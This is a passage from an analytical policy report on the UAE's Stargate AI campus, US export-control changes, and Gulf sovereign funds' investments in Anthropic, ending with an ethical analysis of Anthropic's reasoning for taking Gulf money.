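The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before both the compliance deadline and the ceremony in Abu Dhabi. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and burden companies with new requirements. On the day of the withdrawal, Fortune (2025) reported that the administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips every year through 2027. At 2.5 kilowatts each, one year's chips would need 1.25 gigawatts, more than Stargate UAE's capacity. According to other reports, G42 would receive a fifth of the chips and American companies the rest.

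Shipments started more slowly. The administration reportedly left G42 out of its first approvals, and G42 responded that it could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved, with conditions, exports of chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and the same amount to Saudi Arabia's Humain, as Varma reported in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. If each GB300 is one processor, G42's 35,000 would need only about 88 megawatts. But Nvidia also uses the name for a module that holds two processors. If the license counts modules, G42 could buy 70,000 processors, which would need about 175 megawatts and fit Peng Xiao's statement about the first phase much better.

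In July 2026, Washington went much further with a new rule in the Federal Register. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moves the UAE into a group of favored trading partners and lets certain buyers there receive AI chips without a license.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Many military and dual-use goods without a license | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
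| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| OpenAI, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but the US intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |

The agencies' exemption does not cover state-owned corporations, and other companies can apply to join the list. Anthropic, whose chief executive had opposed large data centers in the Gulf, is not on the list. The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user have approval, and US bans on particular uses and users still apply. But the rule does not limit the number of chips.

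*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites reasons for the change that had little to do with AI, namely the UAE's defense partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It adds that the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also cites the revenue American technology companies stood to gain.

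The expiry date gives Washington some leverage. If G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply again to keep their status. The notice does not define a US company. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that a new US-based vehicle was another option. G42 declined to comment. It already has American shareholders in Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but a majority sale would put it under American control.

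Whether US approval is reassuring depends partly on why officials gave it. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, shortly before Trump returned to office. Democrats raised the purchase at a congressional hearing in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, answered that the United States wants to export AI chips and that the UAE had received nothing it could not have gotten otherwise. TNW found no ruling that anyone had acted improperly. Still, the purchase is a reason to evaluate the safeguards themselves instead of treating a license as proof that they work.

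### Theft of model weights

A data center that runs ChatGPT must store a copy of the model's weights, because its chips load them into memory. The files are small enough to fit on a few storage drives. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, and OpenAI can't take the copy back.

A thief could break in over the internet, recruit an employee or tamper with the hardware. The first threat is much the same in Texas as in Abu Dhabi. The other two depend more on location, because the host government has a say over who enters the country, who works on the site and what passes through customs.

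The main safeguard claimed is operation by two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 also has what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment for American chips. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a State Department statement that describes this environment as already operational. Encryption can make a stolen drive useless, and recent Nvidia chips can shield a model from the people who run the server. These measures would probably stop ordinary criminals, but they are less certain to stop a capable state that has years to attack the site from outside and inside.

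OpenAI could reduce the danger more easily by keeping its strongest models in the United States and serving older or smaller ones from Abu Dhabi. The announced terms do not require this. The diffusion rule would have required a license to export frontier model weights, and the July 2026 rule does not replace that requirement.

### Diverted chips and remote users

Someone in China could gain access to American chips in the UAE by smuggling them out or by renting them over the internet. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when the campus deal was made public, argued that smuggling would be easy to catch because the server racks each weigh more than a ton and an inspector can count them. Counting racks is a good way to detect smuggling, at least from a known building, but it can't detect a Chinese company renting time on the chips through a front company, because the racks don't move.

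The two governments promised to strengthen checks on customers' identities to guard against remote use. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture," a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. By April, the State Department was saying only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" such a system. Three months later, Washington gave G42 license-free access. It may have had private assurances by then, but it did not make the new rule conditional on the system's completion.

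OpenAI's presence makes diversion less likely in its own part of the campus. Chips running ChatGPT can't train a Chinese model at the same time, and OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in keeping outsiders off its machines. The risk is greater in any capacity G42 rents to others.

### Seizure and pressure by the host

The UAE could seize the data center, but this is unlikely while its relations with the United States are good, because it would lose American spare parts, software support and future shipments, and damage an alliance it relies on against Iran. It also has less to gain from seizure than it did, because its agencies and armed forces can now import the same chips without a license and run freely downloadable models on them, though they would lack OpenAI's weights.

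A more realistic worry is that OpenAI could come under pressure. If an Emirati security agency wanted a critic's chat records, or looser rules for its own use of a model, Sheikh Tahnoon could raise the request as national security adviser, chairman of OpenAI's landlord and chairman of one of its investors. OpenAI would know what it stood to lose by refusing, so he wouldn't need to threaten anything.

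The claimed safeguard is the framework between the US and UAE governments. Its published commitments deal mainly with keeping American technology away from third countries and do much less to protect people in the UAE from their own government. American ownership of G42 would help somewhat, because OpenAI's landlord would then answer to shareholders outside the ruling family, but the police, courts and power supply would remain Emirati.

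### What the Iran war changed

After American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began a war in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

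Before the war, the Gulf states had promoted themselves to investors as safe havens. The strikes on Amazon's data centers showed that commercial sites can be attacked and that services can stay down for half a year afterward. There is no report of an Iranian strike on Stargate UAE, so we can't tell from the Amazon strikes how it would fare. OpenAI can shift work elsewhere if it has spare capacity, so an attack on one site threatens its service and its partners' money more than the secrecy of its models.

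Six people told Reuters the UAE was revising the campus plan. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. Some of the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, might go inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. OpenAI said it was making good progress.

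These defenses weaken the other safeguards. Several sites are harder for Iran to destroy than one, but also harder for American inspectors to monitor, and satellites can detect little inside a mountain. The mention of military data suggests that the larger network will serve the Emirati armed forces as well as cloud customers, though the report doesn't connect that work with OpenAI.

By December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed that the campus was in service. Khazna, G42's data center company, had finished constructing the two buildings that will deliver the first 200 megawatts, and they were entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment before customers use it. Khazna was also preparing for the next phase. The remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate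 UAE and the other four gigawatts of the campus were still to come.

### OpenAI's reasons and the objections to them

Stargate UAE was the first project in OpenAI for Countries, a program under which OpenAI has since made agreements with other governments. OpenAI launched the program in May 2025 to spread what it calls "democratic AI" as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. Its definition of democratic AI included "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control."

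The announced terms of Stargate UAE do little to meet this unusually clear standard. They regulate who may use the chips and where the chips may go, but don't require the UAE to limit surveillance, release imprisoned critics or let an outside body inspect how its agencies use AI. OpenAI's own usage policy may prevent some abuses of its models, but a company can write such a policy without building a data center in Abu Dhabi. The American government has also given the Emirati state license-free access to chips that OpenAI's policy does not cover.

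OpenAI could argue that access to AI is itself democratic, since an Emirati student or a Pakistani shopkeeper benefits from a capable model whoever rules in Abu Dhabi. But they could also use a model hosted in Texas. A data center in the UAE can respond faster to people nearby, and the Commerce Department notes that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometers of the country. The time saved is small, however, because light crosses even 11,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 55 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to finish an answer. A stronger practical reason to build in the Gulf is extra capacity that OpenAI might not get as quickly elsewhere.

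The argument about China is better supported. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, the ties to China had ended. This is a concrete benefit for the United States, and refusing to sell might have prevented it.

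The size of the benefit depends on what China could have offered instead. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US export control agency, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The US government was then considering letting the UAE alone import 500,000 better chips a year. China could not have matched that, so the United States could have asked for more than it did, such as working controls on remote access before the first large shipments. The case for generosity is stronger over a decade, because Huawei may catch up in that time and the UAE will remember who helped it.

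The deal breaks no specific promise in OpenAI's earlier statements. It fits Altman's 2024 op-ed if the UAE counts as an ally, as the US government now plainly thinks it does. The 2018 Charter forbids enabling anyone to "unduly concentrate power," and whether the project does so depends on uses that have hardly begun.

The Charter's promise to minimize conflicts of interest is harder to keep. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI accepted an investor and a data center landlord that share a chairman, who also works for the government most likely to ask OpenAI for favors. OpenAI could have reduced the conflict by accepting only the investment or only the data center.

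## How Gulf state funds came to own part of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with the Gulf funds have involved shares rather than data centers. Companies owned by Abu Dhabi and Qatar bought the shares between March 2024 and November 2026, first from a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange and then from Anthropic.

### The FTX sale and the Saudi exclusion

The exchange, FTX, paid $500 million for Anthropic shares in 2021 and collapsed a year later. In early 2024 it still owned about 8% of Anthropic, and a court allowed FTX's administrators to sell the stake to repay customers. The investment bank Perella Weinberg ran the sale. Anthropic's founders stayed out of the negotiations but had the right to reject a buyer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

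They reportedly used that right against Saudi Arabia. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* recounts a CNBC report that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told the bankers not to sell to the Saudis. According to The Block, one of CNBC's unnamed sources said Anthropic executives had cited national security. CryptoSlate also mentions Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human rights record, but doesn't attribute those reasons to anyone at Anthropic. All three outlets relied on CNBC, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

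Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund, was also interested in FTX's Anthropic shares, and Anthropic did not rule it out as a buyer. Court documents described in The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* show 24 buyers taking 29.5 million shares. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment, is linked to Mubadala and agreed to pay about $500 million for 16.6 million shares, more than half of the sale and about 3% of Anthropic. The trading firm Jane Street was second, at $100 million.

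The shares were non-voting Class B stock and the money went to FTX's creditors, so the Saudis would have gained no say over Anthropic, and Anthropic would have received none of their money. Anthropic still rejected them as buyers, which suggests that in 2024 its founders objected to some governments owning even a passive stake. That makes it harder for Anthropic to defend a later Gulf investment solely on the grounds that the investor has no control.

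Excluding Saudi investors also cost Anthropic little, since FTX's creditors bore the loss if turning away a bidder lowered the price. But turning away Abu Dhabi would have cost Anthropic just as little, so the need for money can't explain why it treated the two differently. Ties to China don't easily explain it either, since Abu Dhabi's G42 was under suspicion in Washington that winter over its Chinese partners. Anthropic may have had a good reason to trust Mubadala more than a Saudi fund, but it has not published one.

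### Anthropic's own funding rounds

Qatar was the first Gulf state known to have invested in one of Anthropic's own rounds. In September 2025, two months after Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had "previously ignored." That is true of Anthropic's fundraising, but it had let a Mubadala-linked company buy FTX's Anthropic shares eighteen months before the round.

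QIA also took part in the next two rounds, in February and May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX co-led the February round. Lead investors usually negotiate the price and terms and invest more than most others, but MGX shared the role with several firms. Varghese reports that MGX already owned some Anthropic shares by then. In May, GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and a co-lead of that round, listed MGX among many "significant investors" in its announcement.

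Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names only technology companies as buyers in the private sale, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom. MGX bought more shares in the public offering.

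| Transaction | Amount raised | Valuation | Known Gulf buyers | Value of $1 invested, at the first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX's sale, March 2024 | $884 million, paid to FTX | $18.4 billion | ATIC, about $500 million | $32 |
| Private round, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA, amount undisclosed | About $7 |
| Private round, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX and QIA, amounts undisclosed | About $4 |
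| Private round, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX and QIA, amounts undisclosed | $1.65 |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $93.5 billion | $1.5 trillion | MGX, amount undisclosed | $1.17 |

The date and price of MGX's first purchase are also undisclosed. ATIC's purchase is the only one by a Gulf state fund whose size is public, and Anthropic received no money from it.

### What the Gulf investors gained

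The last column of the table needs adjusting. Investors paid $589.01 a share in May 2026, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*, but $83 in November, even though Anthropic's valuation had risen by more than half. These prices are consistent only if Anthropic split each old share into about ten new ones. So the buyers of FTX's shares, who paid about $30 each, paid about $3 for each of today's shares. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at $97.17, 32 times that price.

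The return on the February 2026 investment has to be calculated from valuations. Anthropic was worth $380 billion after that round and $900 billion just before the next one, in May, so a dollar grew to about $2.37. That amount then grew 1.65 times by the first-day close, for a total of about 3.9 times the original investment (2.37 × 1.65). The September figure comes from the same method. Both figures are slightly too high because they ignore shares that Anthropic issued to employees in between.

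An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the first-day close, as Varghese reports. MGX has not said what it paid, so its rate of return is unknown, but we can work out how much it would have needed to invest at each price to gain that much:

- In the May round, about $31 billion. That is nearly half of the entire round, which is implausible for a fund that didn't lead it.
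- In the February round, about $7 billion.
- At the price of the FTX sale, about $640 million.

Most of the gain must therefore have come from shares MGX bought in February 2026 or earlier. Some of these may have first belonged to ATIC, whose 16.6 million shares would now be 166 million, worth $16.1 billion at the first-day close. If Mubadala, which helped found MGX, passed those shares to MGX, they would account for most of MGX's gain. If ATIC kept them, the two Abu Dhabi investors together gained about $36 billion.

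These are paper profits, and they shrank quickly. The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day, according to Zinner. A week later, Anthropic's finance chief sold some of his shares at about $90 to $92, according to *Form 4* (Rao, 2026). At those prices, MGX's gain would have been more than $1 billion smaller.

Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer who also builds data centers, made the best-known private profit. In 2024 his company, DAMAC, paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of FTX's Anthropic shares. He now values his stake at around $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

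That would be a sixtyfold return if all of it came from the original $50 million, but it didn't, because Sajwani says he has bought more in every round since. The FTX shares alone would be 16.7 million shares today:

16.7 million × $97.17 = about $1.6 billion

Forbes puts Sajwani's entire holding at $1.9 billion and says nearly three-quarters of it came from FTX. That is about $1.4 billion, which fits the calculation once the price fell back. The rest of his $3 billion is hard to check because DAMAC hasn't published the size of its holding.

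Unlike the profit of Sajwani, a businessman, MGX's profit goes at least partly to the state of Abu Dhabi, though other investors in its fund may share it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, $20 billion would pay for nearly half a gigawatt of data centers. MGX and its partners have already bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of data centers in France with Mistral, a French AI company. So even a fund with no say over Anthropic can use its profit from Anthropic to gain control of computing power elsewhere.

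MGX also gained some prestige by publicly associating itself, an arm of the Emirati state, with Anthropic's reputation for caution. It said the May round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research."

### Votes, board seats and information

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the draft prospectus for the listing, describes two classes of ordinary shares: Class A, with one vote per share, and Class N, with no votes and holders who are "primarily strategic business partners." That phrase fits Amazon and Google better than a sovereign wealth fund, so QIA and MGX probably hold Class A shares. The shares MGX bought in the public offering are Class A, because Anthropic sold only that class in the offering. Gulf ownership has therefore moved from FTX's non-voting stock to voting shares.

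The votes give MGX very little influence, though. Its stake must be worth at least as much as its gain, so it owned at least $20 billion of stock at the first-day close, or about 206 million shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares. MGX owns at least 1.5% of Anthropic, and about 2% if it bought everything at February's price.

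If all of those shares can vote, MGX has between 1% and 2% of the general shareholder vote. The founders hold a majority of that vote, so as long as they agree, MGX and QIA can't decide the outcome, even together.

A board seat would give a fund more influence than its votes do, since a director sees confidential plans and can argue against them. Anthropic gave the venture capital firm Spark Capital board representation when Spark led a $450 million round in 2023, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. There is no report of a similar arrangement for MGX or QIA, although MGX helped lead a round more than sixty times as large.

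Large investors in private companies also usually get financial information that outsiders don't. This matters more for MGX than for most investors, because it also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI and could compare the companies' plans. The right to this information normally ends when a company lists its shares. Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter, and US rules restrict it from giving important news to favored shareholders first. Ordinary information rights cover accounts and budgets, and would not let a fund see a model's weights or use an unreleased model.

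The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can block foreign investments that threaten national security. It can review even a small stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a part in important decisions. A fund that accepts none of these can often avoid a review, which gives both the fund and the company a reason to keep a Gulf stake passive. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether it reviewed any of these purchases.

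### Amazon, Google and the next round of funding

Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic than any Gulf fund is known to. Google holds 13.4%, and Lichtenberg put the two companies' stakes at $308 billion at the offer price. All their shares are Class N, which have no vote. Contracts also limit the size of their stakes. Fortune (2026) reported that Google may not own more than 15%. Amazon has notes that would raise its share to 23.6% if fully converted, but it can convert them only while its stake is no higher than 12%.

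Google and Amazon have influence over Anthropic through their business with it, which can give an investor a strong hold over the company even without a vote. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, even if it doesn't use all the computing power. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies may put their own need for computing power ahead of its own, and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate."

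MGX and QIA are in roughly the opposite position, since they probably have votes but neither is known to supply Anthropic's chips or sell its models. Their most likely source of influence was the next funding round. Anthropic raised $108 billion in three private rounds within nine months, and QIA invested in all three. A company that expects to ask the same fund for money again in a few months has a reason not to offend it, for example by criticizing its government or opposing chip sales to its country.

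That reason would be much stronger if the funds supplied a third of each round than if they supplied a fiftieth, but the amounts are undisclosed. The other evidence suggests that Anthropic could have replaced them. None of the six co-leads named in the May announcement is from the Gulf, and the Reuters list of key investors that KSL carried in October includes Singapore's GIC but neither Gulf fund. Neither fund is reported to have asked Anthropic for a favor, though such a request could easily stay private.

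The listing weakened this kind of influence further. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, so Anthropic could have filled the sale without MGX. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's October filing. Anthropic will eventually need more money, but it can now raise it from anyone who buys stocks or bonds, and Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more under certain conditions.

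By going public, Anthropic also gave up the power to vet its investors, which it had used in 2024, because anyone it might refuse can buy its shares on an exchange. A Saudi fund can now buy Class A shares through a broker unless the US government objects, and this time the shares would carry votes. Outsiders would probably learn of a purchase from the quarterly reports that large investment managers file with American regulators. The first reports covering Anthropic's shares are due in February 2027.

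## Anthropic's internal case for taking Gulf money

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack memo that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the memo and published extracts. Amodei was writing to people who knew the company's warnings about authoritarian AI, and he dwelt on the drawbacks as well as the benefits. The memo is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's reasoning than a press release would be, although he may still have been selective in what he told staff.

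### The reasons for taking the money

Amodei's main reason was the amount of money. He put the capital in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and wrote that without it, staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder." Anthropic wants to build frontier models itself so that it can study their dangers and influence how others build them.

If anything, his estimate was low. QIA alone manages about $524 billion, and MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg Law. No fund puts everything into one company, but Amodei guessed that Anthropic could get "many billions." That was a lot for a company whose latest funding round, in March 2025, had raised $3.5 billion.

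Amodei then distinguished money from technology. Anthropic had opposed large data centers in the Gulf because authoritarian governments could use the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. A shareholder gets no chips and can't run a model, so he thought Anthropic could accept a "narrowly scoped, purely financial" investment without handing over anything dangerous. The distinction is sound at the time of the sale but weakens over time, because a fund can spend its profits on its own data centers.

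Amodei accepted that the deals would enrich dictators. Quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he called this "a real downside" but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. That is true, but few critics ask for a rule that strict. A company could easily follow a narrower one, such as refusing major investments from governments that jail their critics. Anthropic had applied a similar rule to Saudi Arabia a year earlier.

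His last argument was that other companies had already gone further. He wrote that they typically seemed to think it was fine to move their largest training runs, of five gigawatts, to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Five gigawatts is five times the size of Stargate UAE, so Amodei was describing what he thought rivals would accept rather than what they had done. He wanted Anthropic to make up some of its disadvantage while remaining "less objectionable" than its rivals.

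Amodei also described selling Anthropic's models in the region as "pure positive," which was too optimistic. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an operation linked to the UAE had misused its AI to target the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE bans. Sergie (2026) reports in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood* that the operation used about 300 fake social media accounts and gathered information about journalists, UN officials and European lawmakers. The people behind it might have gained access even if Anthropic had never sought customers in the Gulf, but a bigger business there gives such people more opportunities.

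### The costs Amodei conceded

Amodei expected the investors to gain some soft power. If a fund might invest again in the next round, Anthropic would find it a bit harder to refuse the fund's other requests, such as one for a data center. He worried that the largest sums would be hard to get without agreeing to some of these requests. He wanted to see how much Anthropic could raise without such concessions and then "hold firm" if the investors asked for more.

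This is a statement of intent by people who would lose money by keeping to it. Anthropic could have protected itself better by capping the Gulf share of each round or publishing the amounts, so that outsiders could see any growing dependence, but it has published neither a cap nor the amounts. Still, its report on the Emirati-linked operation is some evidence that it kept to its stated intent. The report embarrassed the UAE two months before Anthropic's stock market listing, and MGX still bought more shares in the listing.

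A second drawback was that standards would erode. Amodei said Anthropic had wanted the US government to block big Gulf data centers because, without a central authority, there would be "a race to the bottom" in which each company gained by getting closer to the region's rulers. Anthropic had failed to prevent that race and, he said, was now stuck with it. He didn't say how much Anthropic's own participation would speed it up.

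He also predicted that people would accuse the company of hypocrisy, complaining that the outside world was "always looking for hypocrisy" and understood the substance poorly. Within days, Kurko (2025) called the plan an "ethical reversal" in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* presented it as part of a wider retreat from ethics by AI companies that need money.

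In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper warning that authoritarian governments must not lead in AI. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, pointed out that the paper never mentioned Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. This was a better argument than Amodei had prepared for, because even if it is consistent to warn about autocracies while taking money from one, readers of the warning have good reason to want to know about the money.

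### Calling for a ban and then joining in

The memo's central claim is Amodei's reply to the charge of hypocrisy. He wrote that it is "perfectly consistent" to argue that nobody should be allowed to do something and then to do it reluctantly if that policy fails and everyone else does it. People often behave this way, as when a politician supports a cap on campaign donations but accepts large ones while her opponent does.

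Simple numbers show when this works. Suppose a careful lab and its rival are each deciding whether to take money from a Gulf fund. A lab that takes the money while the other refuses gets 3 points ahead, and the other falls 3 points behind. Each deal also does 2 points of harm to the world, for example by enriching an autocrat. The careful lab counts all of that harm as its own loss, whichever lab caused it. Its scores are then:

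| | Rival refuses | Rival takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful lab refuses** | 0 | −5 (3 behind, 2 of harm) |
| **Careful lab takes the money** | +1 (3 ahead, 2 of harm) | −4 (level, 4 of harm) |

The careful lab's preferred outcome is to take the money while its rival refuses, but no law would bring that about. A ban on all labs would give it a payoff of 0. If the ban fails and the rival takes the money, the careful lab gets −4 by taking it too and −5 by refusing. It can therefore campaign sincerely for the ban and still take the money if the ban fails.

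Joining makes sense only if the competitive ground the lab recovers is worth more than the harm its own deal adds. If each deal did 4 points of harm instead of 2, the lab would score −7 by refusing and −8 by joining, so it should refuse even though its rival hasn't.

The table also treats the ban as finally dead. Suppose instead that a ban could still pass later, and that it would bring both labs back to 0. If the chance of that is 10% whatever the careful lab does, joining is still better. But the lab's choice might affect the chance. Say a ban has a 30% chance if the lab stays out and a 10% chance if it joins:

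- Staying out: 70% × −5 = −3.5
- Joining: 90% × −4 = −3.6

Now staying out is slightly better. With a 10% chance after joining, the break-even point is a 28% chance after staying out.

If the money is less useful, a much smaller effect on the chance of a ban is enough to justify refusing it. Suppose the money puts a lab only 2.2 points ahead instead of 3. Refusing while the rival accepts then scores −4.2, and the break-even point falls to about 14%. The lab should refuse if taking the money would cut the chance of a ban by more than about four percentage points.

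Joining could reduce the chance of a ban. Legislators may discount warnings from a company that takes the money, and the company may soften its warnings to avoid offending an investor. The company also has less to gain from a ban, which in the table is worth 5 points to a lab that stayed out but only 4 to one that joined. But a richer company can afford more lobbying and may get more attention in Washington.

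Anthropic's situation differs from the table because it had campaigned against Gulf data centers and chip exports, not against selling shares to Gulf funds. In one respect this makes its position easier to defend, because it didn't do what it had wanted to ban. But it also means Amodei's principle justifies more than he intended. Taken literally, the principle would allow Anthropic to build its own data center in Abu Dhabi once enough rivals had done so. Only his separate argument about the supply chain rules that out.

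### When joining is defensible

A company that joins in after a ban fails can defend its decision if joining adds little harm, it keeps working for the ban, and it has said where it would stop.

It is hard to say how much harm Anthropic's participation added. MGX already owned shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it didn't need Anthropic to become an important AI investor. But its stake in Anthropic was a particularly good investment. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on the fund's success, and MGX put its paper gain at about $20 billion.

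Anthropic may have been able to prevent only a small part of that gain. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks in February 2026 to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars." Even $900 million invested then would have gained only about $2.6 billion by the first day of trading. Unless MGX invested far more, much of its profit probably came from shares it already owned.

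Anthropic has kept working for stricter rules. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, November 30, 2026) reported that Amodei was pressing Congress to strengthen export controls. Taking Gulf money didn't stop him from speaking out, though the article doesn't show whether it made legislators less willing to listen.

Anthropic's case for taking Gulf money is weakest on limits. Amodei drew a line at chips and data centers, but in a private message that became public only because someone leaked it. Anthropic has not published a maximum share for Gulf funds or said what the UAE or Qatar would have to do for it to refuse their money.

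### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse for decades. The classic treatment is Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks his country shouldn't do such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that a hired killer or torturer could make the same excuse, and that most of us would not take it seriously. Yet he finds the excuse hard to refute if we judge actions by their consequences.

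A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, doesn't think this helps. We have to describe the action fully, so the question becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job *when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*. Nothing would change, which was the scientist's original argument for taking the job.

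Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, and his refusal may slightly change what his colleagues think of weapons work. He can also campaign against it. If he takes the job, he can still campaign, but less effectively, because he will look like a hypocrite to people who aren't used to subtle reasoning.

Amodei noticed the same problem fifty years later, but he treated the appearance of hypocrisy as a communications problem caused by an ill-informed public. For Glover, that appearance is one of the consequences of taking the job, so it counts against taking it even if the public is mistaken. If Anthropic's warnings about autocracy persuade fewer people because of its investors, that is a loss even if people are being unfair to the company.

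Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's action changes what others do, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Amodei's race to the bottom is a spiral. Glover admits that side effects don't always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. He contrasts this scientist with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal would attract attention. Anthropic, as a leading lab known for its caution, was much closer to Russell's position.

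In another of Glover's examples, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice what any single bandit took, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a lab can't excuse a deal just because the deal adds only slightly to a ruler's wealth.

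Derek Parfit rejected this way of dividing up responsibility in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines 100 trapped miners whom four people can save by standing on a platform together. By Glover's arithmetic, each rescuer saves 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to step in, and one of the four could save ten other people elsewhere, that rescuer should clearly go, because the miners will be saved without him. So what a person should do depends partly on whether someone else will do it anyway.

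However, Parfit didn't think this excused everyone. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, we should ask what would have happened if OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all refused Gulf money. MGX could still have bought shares in listed companies such as Google and Nvidia, but it would have had a much smaller stake in the leading American labs. If the stake it has now does harm, each lab that sold part of it is partly to blame, even if that lab's own sale made no difference.

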